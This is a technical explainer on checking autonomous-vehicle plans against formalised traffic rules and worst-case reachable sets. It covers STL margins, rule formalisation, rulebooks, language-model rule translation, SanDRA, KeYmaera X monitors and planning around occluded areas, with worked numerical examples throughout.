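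The field of view can impose the lowest speed limit. Suppose a car in fog can see 60 m ahead, reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s it would cover 10 m while reacting and 50 m while braking, so it could only just stop for a stationary vehicle at the edge of its view. It would have to stay at or below 20 m/s even if the posted limit were higher.

For a fixed limit of 22 m/s, the STL formula is "always $v \le 22$". STL also gives each moment a margin, which is the distance from the measured value to the limit. For a plan with speeds of 20, 21, 23 and 22.5 m/s, the margins are 2, 1, −1 and −0.5 m/s. "Always" takes the smallest:

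$$\rho = \min_t\,(22 - v_t) = \min(2,\ 1,\ -1,\ -0.5) = -1$$

A plan that violates a speed rule by 1 m/s has a margin of −1 m/s. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. A program can combine these operations to calculate a single margin for a long formula.

The margin is useful because a yes-or-no verdict is the same for 22.1 and 40 m/s. The margin also gives a planner a direction for improvement, and REDriver uses STL to repair plans that violate a rule. If the speed measurement can be wrong by 0.3 m/s, the monitor can require a margin of at least 0.3 m/s.

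A single margin also doesn't show how long a plan breaks a rule. A plan that reaches 23 m/s for a tenth of a second gets the same −1 as one that stays at 23 m/s throughout. When a formula joins a speed limit and a distance with "and", computing the margin means comparing metres per second with metres, so the result depends on how the engineer scaled them. It is therefore better to report a separate margin for each rule than a single margin for the whole traffic code.

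### Overtaking on the right

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many countries base their traffic laws, forbids overtaking on the right except in congested traffic. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, express this in LTL. Their predicates record whether the ego vehicle is behind the other vehicle ($b$), to its right ($r$) or in front of it ($f$):

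$$\neg\,\text{congested} \Rightarrow \Box\,\neg\big(b \wedge \bigcirc(b\ U\ r\ U\ f)\big)$$

$\Box$ is another symbol for "always", $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step" and $U$ means "until". The formula forbids one particular sequence, in which the ego vehicle starts behind the other vehicle, moves to its right and ends up in front. Because "until" allows any number of steps, it does not matter how long the car spends alongside. The 2019 paper tests the formula on made-up sequences, including these:

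| Ego vehicle's position relative to the other vehicle | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Behind, behind, left, in front | Pass |
| Behind, behind, right, behind | Pass |
| Right, right, in front, in front | Pass |
| Behind, right, right, in front | Fail |

The third sequence passes because the car was never behind the other vehicle. That is reasonable for a complete drive, but if a monitor checks each plan separately, every new plan passes once the car is alongside, because it starts with "right". An overtaking manoeuvre may also be longer than a plan. With a speed advantage of 10 km/h, a car 4.5 m long needs almost 18 s to get from 20 m behind a similar car to 20 m in front of it, while an Alpamayo plan covers 6.4 s. The monitor should therefore append each plan to a record of roughly the last half minute and evaluate the combined sequence.

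Maierhofer and colleagues instead forbid the ego vehicle to drive faster than a vehicle to its left, which the monitor can check at a single moment without tracking a sequence. The monitor would flag the third sequence, since the car has to be faster to get in front, and also the second, in which the car draws alongside on the right and drops back. The two teams started from the same prohibition, but their rules give different results for half of the table.

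German law adds further exceptions. To organise them, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, split each rule into a premise, which determines when it applies, and a conclusion, which describes lawful behaviour. Every exception becomes a negated condition in the premise. The ban on passing on the right then applies under the condition

$$\neg\,\text{diverging lane} \wedge \neg\,\text{acceleration lane} \wedge \neg\,\text{dense traffic} \wedge (\neg\,\text{built-up area} \vee \text{motorway})$$

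where $\vee$ means "or". The brackets are easy to overlook. Without them, by the usual order of operations, the ban would apply on every motorway, even in dense traffic. The 2020 version also redefines the positions so that they partly overlap, because German courts treat merely passing a vehicle as overtaking. The forbidden sequence is the same as in 2019, but it now covers more manoeuvres.

Esterle and colleagues then checked their formulas against recordings of human drivers merging in Germany and China. A formula that nearly everyone violated would probably have been wrong. About one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind, and the German drivers followed too closely about 8 percent of the time. A monitor with the same thresholds would reject a good deal of the ordinary driving that many neural planners learn to imitate.

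### Rules that the plan is too short to decide

A plan that ends halfway through a manoeuvre can leave a rule undecided. A monitor can detect a violation of an "always" rule within the plan, but it cannot confirm compliance from the plan alone, because later driving could still break the rule. An "eventually" rule is satisfied once its condition is met within the plan. If the plan ends before that happens, the condition could still be met later.

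Esterle and colleagues (2019) extend the plan by repeating its last state forever, and warn that this may cause inaccuracies. If the plan ends with the car to the right of another vehicle, the car never gets in front in the extended version, so the plan satisfies a rule against overtaking on the right. A plan that ends during a lawful overtaking manoeuvre violates a rule that the car must eventually return to its lane.

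Maierhofer and colleagues evaluate their rules only up to the end of the available data. This works well for recordings, but a monitor in a moving car has to predict what happens next to evaluate one of the rules. That rule forbids the ego vehicle from moving into the right-hand lane if a car ahead on the slip road is going to join the motorway. If the other car joins after 8 s and the prediction covers only 6.4 s, the monitor does not apply the rule when it should.

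A monitor can return "undecided" as a third verdict and use assumptions to keep it rare. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez show this for missing measurements in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*. In their example, the last three readings of a computer's load must not add up to more than 15. The first reading is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that carries a range from step to step computes a total between 12 and 20 and cannot decide. If the monitor instead keeps the missing reading as a symbol, the symbol cancels out and the total is 16, a definite violation.

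The values after the plan ends are also missing, but physics limits what they can be. Suppose a plan ends with the car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m before the line at a red light. The car has not crossed the line, but it would need 33 m to stop even if it braked at 6 m/s². Unless the signal changes, every continuation violates the rule, so the monitor can reject the plan now. If the plan ended 40 m before the line, the car could still stop in time, so the verdict would be undecided. The monitor could then accept the plan and check again a tenth of a second later.

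### Scene graphs

The examples so far involve one or two vehicles, but a junction may have ten road users and several lanes and signals. A scene graph represents each road user, lane and signal as a node, and each relation as a labelled link, such as "car A is in lane 2" or "signal 3 controls lane 1". To evaluate a predicate, the monitor searches the graph for a pattern, such as a vehicle that is within 30 m of the junction and in a lane that crosses the ego vehicle's lane. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists scene graphs among the representations that connect neural perception to formal rules, because safety requirements refer to objects and relations rather than pixels.

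Separate graphs of successive moments do not show which car in one graph is the same as a car in the next. This matters at an American four-way stop, where the car that arrives first goes first. A monitor can establish from the graphs that one car was waiting when the ego vehicle arrived and that one car is waiting now, but not that they are the same car. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues address this with scene-flow specifications, which can pick out a road user in one graph and refer to it again in later ones. Evaluating the rule then depends on the tracker identifying each road user consistently. If a passing van hides the waiting car and the tracker then gives that car a new identity, the monitor can no longer determine who arrived first.

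Another approach uses a logic with operators for space. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) separates the spatial and temporal aspects of each traffic rule, then combines them in a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks.

### Vague words and local law

According to Maierhofer and colleagues, traffic law is vague because courts have to be able to judge cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so its developers can use precise thresholds, but someone has to choose them.

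Courts have defined a few of the vague terms in traffic rules. For "substantially higher speed", Esterle and colleagues found a ruling that requires trucks to be at least 10 km/h faster, and they applied the same figure to cars because they had no other. They found no legal figure for "dense traffic" that a car could use, so they counted traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles are within 20 m. Another team could reasonably choose six vehicles or 30 m, and the ban on passing on the right would then apply in different places.

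Replacing a vague phrase can also change the type of rule. Esterle and colleagues replaced the duty to move back "as soon as possible" with a weaker rule, a ban on moving back before there is a safe distance to the car behind. A car can comply with this ban by staying in the left lane for the rest of its journey. An assessor should compare the restated rule with the original to catch such changes, which are easier to see in words than in symbols.

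Both the thresholds and the rules vary between countries. The German rule that cars take turns where a lane ends, the zipper merge, is not in the Vienna Convention, and only some US states have begun to adopt it. A sensible design keeps local law in tables that engineers can replace. For junctions, Maierhofer and colleagues give each sign and direction a priority number, and the car with the higher number goes first. A car going straight along a priority road has 5, a car turning left from it has 4, a car at a give-way sign has 2, and a car at a stop sign has 1. The predicates carry over to other countries, but the numbers come from German law. The rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police officers' signals and assume a clear view, so a monitor based on them alone would be of limited help at a city junction.

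### Conflicting rules and rulebooks

Two rules in the same traffic code can contradict each other. In Germany's code, the StVO, the zipper merge rule requires drivers in the continuing lane to let others in, while another rule gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way. Esterle and colleagues note that the StVO does not make either rule an exception to the other, and that courts often divide the blame after a crash. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* proposes running formalised rules in parallel to find potential conflicts in advance.

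More often, the rules conflict only in a particular scene, as when a broken-down lorry leaves no way past except across a solid line. A rulebook deals with such cases by ranking rules by importance, so that a car that cannot obey all of them violates the least important. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes the same idea in work on the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. For the lorry, the choice might look like this:

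| Plan | Collides | Crosses the solid line | Blocks traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait behind the lorry | No | No | Yes |
| Pull out when the oncoming lane is clear | No | Yes | No |
| Pull out in front of an oncoming car | Yes | Yes | No |

If the rules rank in the order of the columns, waiting is the best plan, and the car stays behind the lorry until someone tows the lorry away. If the rule against blocking traffic ranks above the rule against crossing the solid line, the car pulls out, but it may also cross the line to pass a slow tractor. Engineers can fix this by adding a more specific rule, such as "do not wait more than 30 s behind a stationary obstruction while the oncoming lane is clear", and ranking it above the solid-line rule. Pulling out then becomes the better plan after 30 s. So ranking the rules reduces the number of exceptions engineers must write, but does not eliminate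 them.

To apply a rulebook, the monitor also needs alternative plans to compare. If it receives only one plan, it can detect that the plan crosses a solid line, but not whether the crossing was necessary. It could compare the plan with the fallback, which in this scene is probably to stop behind the lorry. Otherwise the planner has to submit several candidate plans.

### Translating rules with language models

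Writing formulas by hand is slow, and every country has its own traffic code, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to translate twenty rules about solid white lines, derived from German court decisions, into the logic programming language Prolog. Their prompt has the model first identify who may or may not do what and under which conditions, then describe the scene in words, including facts the rule leaves out, and finally write the Prolog code.

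For the rule against overtaking in the oncoming lane, the model added that the two lanes are adjacent and run in opposite directions, and that the solid line separates them. The written rule omits these details because a human reader would assume them.

The researchers judged 15 of the 20 translations correct, compared with 12 for a prompt that contained 19 worked examples and 11 for a version that started from simplified English. The lead over the 12 is weak evidence for the staged prompt. The two methods differed on only five rules, and the staged prompt did better on four of them. The failures are more informative:

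- No method captured a rule that if a lane is too narrow for overtaking without crossing the line, the driver must not start to overtake.
- For vague terms, the model often wrote predicates such as "safe distance" without a number, so the code cannot run on real data.
- "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban, because Prolog has no built-in temporal operators.
- The model did not reliably establish which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

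An error rate of one in four is far too high for a monitor, but it may be acceptable for a first draft that an expert corrects. Zin and colleagues describe an earlier system, TR2MTL, that drafts MTL formulas in this way. In their own study, people checked every translation by hand.

Software can do part of the checking. Zheng and colleagues require generated specifications to pass checks of syntax, of types (so that no formula compares a speed with a distance) and of satisfiability, which rules out formulas that every plan violates. Each rule should also be traceable to a requirement and consistent with the system's observed behaviour. Engineers should also test for formulas that no plan can violate. For example, if a model generates a rule whose premise requires the car to be both stationary and overtaking, the rule never applies and so cannot raise an alarm.

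These checks cannot detect a well-formed rule that has the wrong meaning. To find such errors, an expert can write short sequences with known verdicts, as in the overtaking table, and test every translation against them. The expert should base the sequences on the law rather than the formula, since otherwise the sequences and the formula may contain the same misunderstanding.

### Rules inside the planner

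Developers can also build rules into the planner. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) uses answer set programming, in which a solver looks for conclusions consistent with a set of logical rules. For each scene, a language model suggests three to six actions based on the detected objects. The solver combines these with fixed safety rules and resolves conflicts by rank, with emergencies first, then precautions, then legal compliance and efficiency. It outputs one of nine actions, such as "yield", and one of six target speeds.

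The decision then influences the plan without dictating it. The network converts it into learned numbers that shift its internal planning query and the starting speed of a simple vehicle model. The vehicle model produces a trajectory, and the network adds a correction of limited size:

$$\tau_{final} = \tau_{physics} + \lambda \tanh(\tau_{residual})$$

In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian steps out 4.5 m ahead of a car travelling at 6.9 m/s, and the solver decides to yield with a target speed of zero. The network lowers the vehicle model's starting speed by about 2 m/s and initially brakes at about 2 m/s². To stop within 4.5 m, the real car would have to brake at an average of 5.3 m/s². The paper does not give the later braking values, so the plan may be safe, but the decision to stop does not guarantee it. A monitor that compares the plan with the car's measured speed should reject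 the plan unless the correction removes the 2 m/s difference in starting speed.

On nuScenes, the design reduced the average collision rate from the base planner's 0.09 percent to 0.075 percent. All of the improvement came at 3 s, where the rate fell from 0.22 to 0.17 percent. The validation set has about 6,000 frames, so the difference is roughly three plans. The test was open-loop, and the researchers calculated the rule decisions in advance because the language model takes about a second per scene. In a real car, they propose running the solver, which takes under 5 ms, on every frame and the language model less often.

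Wei and AbdAlmageed argue that filtering finished trajectories does nothing to improve how the planner generates them. This criticism is fair, and rules inside the planner may well produce better plans. But they cannot replace an outside check, because the network determines the final trajectory and the rules rely on the planner's own list of detected objects. A developer can use both, provided the monitor evaluates the finished trajectory and does not accept the solver's decision as proof that the car will yield.

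## Checking a plan against everything other road users could do

Safe distances and many traffic rules depend on what other road users do while the car follows its plan. A monitor can rely on a prediction of their behaviour or check the plan against everything they could do.

### Why the most likely future is not enough

Planners usually work with the most likely motion of each road user. In the 45 m scene, where both cars travel at 20 m/s, the car ahead will most likely hold its speed. If it does, a plan to hold 20 m/s avoids collision for its full 6.4 s. If the car ahead instead brakes at 8 m/s², the same plan leads to a collision after 3.5 s.

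A better predictor would still miss some dangers, because even the driver ahead may not yet know that a child is about to run into the road. UniAD predicts several possible paths for each road user, but checking a plan against those paths misses any danger that none of them includes.

*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, presents a method for verifying each plan during the drive, because developers cannot check every traffic situation in advance. Althoff and Dolan describe an early version in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), which includes test drives with an automated car. In that version, a plan is safe if the car never occupies space that another road user could occupy at the same moment.

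### One cycle of the check

The space that others could occupy is calculated from their reachable sets, which contain all the states they could be in at each moment. Suppose the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After 2 s, its rear bumper could be anywhere from 69 to 91 m beyond the ego vehicle's present position. After 4 s, the range is 70 to 149 m.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff describe a check that repeats the following steps for every new plan:

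1. Compute all the positions that each road user could lawfully occupy at each moment.
2. Compare the new plan with these positions and find the last moment at which the car could still leave the plan and avoid them all.
3. Compute a fail-safe manoeuvre that branches off the plan at that moment and ends in a state that stays safe, such as standing still in a suitable place.
4. If the manoeuvre exists, adopt the plan up to the branch, with the manoeuvre attached. Otherwise, continue with the plan and manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

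The plan itself does not have to be safe all the way to its end. It only has to be safe until the branch.

"Stays safe" has an exact definition. Let $F(t)$ be the set of all states in which the ego vehicle touches nobody's reachable set at time $t$. The invariably safe set $S(t)$ contains the states from which the car can remain in $F$ at every later time. If $x(t)$ is the car's state when it follows the plan, the branch comes at the time-to-react:

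$$t_{TTR} = \sup\,\{\,t : x(t) \in S(t)\,\}$$

In the 45 m scene, the car ahead needs 25 m to stop at 8 m/s², so it stops 70 m from the ego vehicle's present position. The ego vehicle needs 50 m to stop at 4 m/s². The remaining 20 m take 1.0 s at 20 m/s, so the ego vehicle may follow its plan for at most 1.0 s before it must be able to brake:

| Time (s) | Nearest possible position of the car ahead (m) | Ego vehicle if it follows the plan (m) | Ego vehicle if it brakes from 1.0 s (m) |
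| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 61 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 69 | 40 | 38 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 52 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 62 |
| 6 | 70 | 120 | 70 |

Like the RSS distance, this calculation includes no margin. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the monitor has to trigger them after 0.5 s.

If the car ahead holds its speed, the next cycle starts with the same gap and again allows 1.0 s. The branch moves forward with the following car, which never has to brake. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², its stopping point stays at 70 m, and the time left falls to 0.9 s in the next cycle and 0.8 s in the one after. When no time is left, the monitor can no longer find a manoeuvre for a plan that holds speed, and the following car carries out the stored one. The worst-case check therefore doesn't interrupt ordinary driving in this scene, even though the later part of the plan fails the check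 in every cycle.

For the manoeuvre, Pek and Althoff try braking first, because passengers usually prefer it in an emergency. If braking is not enough, the car may swerve into an adjacent lane, provided the lane is free of other road users' reachable sets. At high speed, swerving can need less room than braking. With a reaction time of 0.2 s, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² and a sideways distance of 3.5 m, the car is in the next lane after 1.5 s. By their formula, a gap of about 9 m is then enough, compared with 29 m for braking. Including the time to straighten up, which the formula leaves out, would increase the swerving gap to about 17 m.

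Pek and Althoff's fail-safe planner computes the motion along the road first and the sideways motion second. Each is a convex optimisation problem, which a solver can handle quickly without getting stuck on a poor local solution. When the two motions are incompatible, the car keeps its previous manoeuvre. They exclude machine learning from this step because the planner has to meet strict deadlines and be auditable.

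They tested the method on recordings of urban traffic and on a BMW 7 Series, where some tests used random steering and acceleration commands instead of a sensible plan. They conclude that the method could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious.

Computation grows with the number of road users, so checking a plan can take much longer at a busy junction than on an empty road. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff compute a coarse, cautious result first and refine it while time remains. Running out of time can make the monitor reject a safe plan, but it does not make it accept an unsafe one.

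### The guarantee and its assumptions

Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the car always has a safe option. It starts at a standstill and stays there unless the first plan passes verification. Once the car is following a verified plan, it also has an attached manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. If the next plan passes, the car switches to that plan and its manoeuvre. If the next plan fails, the car follows the old plan to the branch and then carries out the old manoeuvre. The car is safe in both cases, and the same argument applies to the following cycle.

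The proof does not depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network. It does depend on six other assumptions, and each can fail in the 45 m scene:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| The car starts in a safe state | The monitor starts when the gap is already too short for any manoeuvre |
| The car detects every relevant road user, and measurement errors stay within stated limits | The sensors miss the car ahead |
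| Other road users stay within their reachable sets | The car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² or hits a lorry and stops at once |
| The ego vehicle can carry out the manoeuvre | Its brakes achieve only 3 m/s² |
| The final state stays safe | A driver behind hits the stationary ego vehicle |
| The stored manoeuvre remains available | The computer that stores it crashes |

The fifth assumption relies on the legal duty of drivers behind to keep their distance. Engineers can allow for small steering and braking errors by enlarging the obstacles slightly.

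Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee holds only if those users behave lawfully. The main advantages of reachable sets are that they work for road layouts and manoeuvres with no ready-made distance formula, and that the car never drives on without a specific way to reach safety.

### Checking a language model's decisions

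*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies the method to decisions from a language model. The system describes the scene in text, and GPT-4o ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". SanDRA translates each pair into a temporal-logic formula, then computes the ego vehicle's reachable set, which contains the states the car could reach while performing the actions and staying clear of all other road users. If the set becomes empty at any step, SanDRA rejects the pair and tries the next one. If all three fail, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

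In one example, the car approached a junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, and the researchers told the model to "drive faster". The model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, but the car's reachable set was empty after 2.4 s. Its third choice, to slow down in the current lane, passed. It failed once the researchers added traffic rules, because the car could not keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids. The fail-safe manoeuvre then brought the car to a standstill.

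SanDRA cannot compute the ego vehicle's reachable set exactly, so it uses a slightly larger set based on a simple model of the car as a moving point. This overestimate is optimistic, whereas overestimating where other road users can go is cautious. An empty set still proves that the decision leaves no safe path. If the set is not empty, the car may be unable to drive through the states in it, so a monitor should still check the final trajectory.

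Lin and colleagues tested several versions in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, with 30 runs in each of three traffic settings. They compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model:

| System and check | Runs without a collision | Average distance in successful runs, by setting | Share of time in fail-safe mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiLu | 67 of 90 | 95–117 m | – |
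| SanDRA, most likely future | 72 of 90 | 94–114 m | 7% |
| SanDRA, most likely future and traffic rules | 89 of 90 | 68–84 m | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, reachable sets | 90 of 90 | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, reachable sets and traffic rules | 90 of 90 | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

Checking plans against reachable sets instead of the most likely future prevented all the collisions and reduced the distance travelled only slightly in the lightest traffic. The traffic-rule check slowed the car much more, mainly because it began most runs closer to the car ahead than the rules allow and had to brake first. Even with both checks, the car avoided collisions and obeyed all three tested rules at only about 20 of the 30 steps in a run.

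SanDRA's horizon was 3 s with the most likely future but only 1.6 s with reachable sets, so the difference in results may partly reflect the shorter horizon. The 90 runs lasted 6 s each, or nine minutes of driving in total, and reused the same ten random seeds.

Verification took 0.033 s on average, compared with 5.56 s for GPT-4o's answer and 0.67 s for a smaller model running locally. At 20 m/s, a car covers 111 m in 5.56 s. Checking all twelve combinations of actions took longer than checking the language model's top three, but less time than waiting for the model's answer. Using the model therefore doesn't save time overall, but it is useful for choosing among safe actions.

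### Monitors derived from machine-checked proofs

A monitor based on reachable sets repeats a demanding computation in every cycle. Engineers can instead do most of the reasoning in advance, so that the monitor only has to evaluate a formula. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that confirmed the car-following part of RSS, can prove that every controller obeying certain limits is safe. A companion technique called ModelPlex then derives the monitor's formula from those limits.

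Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain this with a car that must keep its position $p$ above zero. Its controller chooses a new velocity $v$ at least every $T$ seconds. The limit is

$$p + Tv > 0$$

An engineer uses KeYmaera X to prove that the car's position stays above zero forever if the controller always obeys the limit. With $p = 3$ m and $T = 0.5$ s, the ModelPlex monitor accepts a velocity of −5 m/s, which leaves the car at 0.5 m, and rejects −7 m/s.

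Their main example is a motorway lane with another car ahead of or behind the ego vehicle. Let the gap be $d$, the speeds $v_e$ for the ego vehicle and $v_o$ for the other car, the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking $b$ and the other car's hardest braking $b_{max}$. When the ego vehicle is behind and would still be moving after $T$ seconds, it may choose an acceleration $a$ (above $-b$) if

$$\frac{v_e^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{a}{2}T^2 + v_e T\right) < d + \frac{v_o^2}{2b_{max}}$$

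The left side is the distance the ego vehicle needs if it accelerates at $a$ for $T$ seconds and then brakes. The right side is the distance to the point where the other car could stop. In the 45 m scene, with $a = 2$ m/s² and $T = 0.5$ s, the ego vehicle needs 65.4 m and has 70 m. The smallest permitted gap is 40.4 m, the same as under RSS. With $a = 0$, the ego vehicle passes the check for any $T$ below 1.0 s, which matches the time-to-react.

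The methods agree here because they make the same assumptions about braking. The advantage of the theorem prover is that software has checked each step of the proof, which covers all permitted parameter values and journeys of any length. But the proof covers only one lane and one other car, and extending it takes expert work, whereas software can compute reachable sets for a new junction automatically. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues use the same logic in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* for a different task, in which a ground vehicle must reach a given place with the right heading and speed.

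Prebet and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating in highway-env. It drove flawlessly in the standard simulation but crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead made emergency stops.

They then used the formula in a monitor, which replaced each unsafe action with braking, and in a shield, which chose the safe action that the network rated highest. Neither version crashed in 1,000 runs with emergency stops, and both had an average driving score of 16.5, compared with 5.4 for the unprotected network. All of these runs started in states from which braking could still prevent a collision.

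The formula can also reveal failures that test drives miss. The researchers trained a second network in traffic that often braked suddenly, and it completed 1,000 test runs with emergency stops and never crashed. A verification program then searched for inputs that would make the network choose an action the formula forbids, and found 11,059 regions of such inputs. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in standard traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. The search took 1.9 hours, although the network had only two layers of 16 neurons.

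### Where the proof and the simulator disagreed

The proof applies only to a car that behaves like the mathematical model. Prebet and colleagues found several differences between the model, which follows the written specification of their case study, and the simulator supplied with it:

- **Braking could speed the car up.** The simulator's default "brake" command lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car travels at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the command sets the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates.
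- **Other cars rarely braked hard.** The network had little opportunity to learn how to respond to an emergency stop.
- **The ego vehicle's brakes always worked at full strength.** The specification allows weaker braking.
- **Some speeds were impossible.** The simulator occasionally produced values outside the permitted range.
- **Time steps were too coarse.** In 221 cases, the simulated car crashed even though it made an emergency stop, which contradicts the proof. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

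The researchers retrained the network with a direct brake command to remove the first difference. The other differences would have left the shield inactive in most situations, because in its original form it checks actions only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The researchers relaxed this condition so that the shield only had to confirm that the car was in a state covered by the proof.

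A real car can differ from the model in the same ways. For example, the proof assumes the brakes reach a certain strength as soon as the controller signals them, but real brakes take time to build up pressure.

### When worst-case sets leave no room to drive

The most serious objection to reachable sets is that they can leave a car nowhere to go in dense traffic. Suppose a person stands beside the road and could step into the car's path within $t_p$ seconds. At every point of its approach, the car must be able either to stop before reaching the person or to get there first. If it takes $t_r$ seconds to react and brakes at $b$, its speed must satisfy

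$$v \le 2b\,(t_p - t_r)$$

One possible rule is that a car must be able to stop before a person could step into its path. With braking of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 s, a person who could step out within 1 s limits the car to 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h. If the person could step out within 0.5 s, no speed is low enough. A car that followed this rule could not drive past a busy pavement.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues also warn in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that worst-case assumptions can make planning infeasible or inefficient in dense traffic. Researchers have proposed several remedies, which differ in how much they weaken the guarantee.

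### Assuming lawful behaviour

Pek and Althoff leave unlawful behaviour out of the reachable sets. If the law forbids the person to step out in front of a moving car, the person's set excludes the car's lane, and the monitor no longer holds the car to a low speed. This changes the guarantee from "no collision" to "no collision caused by the ego vehicle". Children sometimes step out anyway, and a monitor that assumes they won't would accept a plan that leaves no time to stop for them.

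The prediction can drop the assumption for a road user who visibly breaks a rule. This helps with a driver who has been speeding for several seconds, but not when the first violation is also the dangerous one. A developer could also drop the assumption from the start for some groups, such as children near the kerb, and accept slower driving around them.

The assumption also depends on how engineers have turned the law into formal rules. Lin and colleagues include the German rule against braking abruptly without a reason. A monitor could use this rule to exclude hard braking by the car ahead, which would allow much shorter gaps. But the monitor cannot detect everything the driver ahead sees. It therefore cannot determine whether that driver has a reason to brake, so the safe choice is to keep hard braking in the set.

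### Learning how each driver behaves

Yang and colleagues' system instead starts with a small reachable set and enlarges it as it observes each driver. It records the accelerations of every nearby car and fits an ellipse around them. The reachable set contains only the motions that accelerations within the ellipse can produce. When a driver's acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the system expands it. The researchers report that the method improved efficiency and comfort while maintaining safety, both in simulations and in experiments with real vehicles.

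The learned set is least reliable when a driver makes an emergency stop for the first time. Suppose the car ahead has never braked harder than 3 m/s² and both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 10 m. If the ego vehicle can brake at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay, the gap is large enough according to the learned set. But if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 35 m ahead of where the ego vehicle was when the braking began, and the ego vehicle needs 60 m to stop. The set expands as soon as the system observes the hard braking, but by then the ego vehicle can avoid a collision only by swerving.

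Yang and colleagues note that their method is compatible with a worst-case analysis if the initial data include the worst-case accelerations. However, their update rule only enlarges the ellipse, so a set that starts with the worst case never shrinks. A developer therefore cannot have both the worst-case guarantee and the shorter gaps for the same car. This makes learned sets better suited to choosing a comfortable plan than to deciding whether a fail-safe manoeuvre is good enough.

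### Planning around hidden areas

Reachable sets must also include road users the car cannot see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a Waymo car hit a vehicle or cyclist hidden by a bus, delivery truck or SUV. A monitor can assume that a lawful road user might be anywhere in a hidden area, but the car may then brake hard when no one is there.

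Their planner uses the worst case to rule out plans and the most likely future to choose among the rest. It builds a tree of possible speed profiles, each a sequence of short segments. A segment stays in the tree only if it avoids the predicted motion of visible road users and if, at its end, the car could still avoid everything that visible or hidden road users might do. The planner then selects the remaining profile with the lowest cost, assuming that no hidden road user emerges.

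The researchers simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s. Its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m, and it could brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s. At 14 m/s it needs 22.4 m to stop, so it has to slow to about 11.3 m/s to be able to stop within 15 m. They compared three planners:

| Planner | Stationary car behind the crest | Empty road behind the crest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores hidden areas | Cannot stop in time | Holds its speed |
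| Ignores hidden areas, but a separate filter checks them | Stops just in time | Makes an emergency stop, then accelerates until the filter intervenes again |
| Allows for hidden areas in its own plan | Stops in time | Slows early and smoothly |

This remedy lets the car slow down for the crest without sudden braking. The planner still prepares for every lawful road user who might be hidden, so the worst-case guarantee is no weaker and the car still has to slow down.

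Like rules built into a neural planner, this kind of preparation cannot replace the outside check. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that a planner could use a learned approximation of the filter for later moments while the exact filter checks the current moment. The guarantee then does not depend on what the network has learned.

Their guarantee also requires the car to perceive everything in its line of sight perfectly. If the car fails to detect a cyclist in an area it classifies as visible and empty, neither the visible nor the hidden set contains that cyclist. The researchers propose treating a small margin at the edge of the visible area as hidden, but this would not help with a cyclist in the middle of the visible area. The simulation was also limited to a single lane, with a road shape given to the planner in advance.

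## Supplying the monitor with facts about the scene

A monitor can apply a correct rule and still make the wrong decision if its data about the road are wrong. In the scene with two cars at 20 m/s, the RSS rule requires a gap of 40.4 m. Suppose the true gap is 38 m but the system measures 45 m. The monitor then accepts a plan to hold speed when it should reject it.

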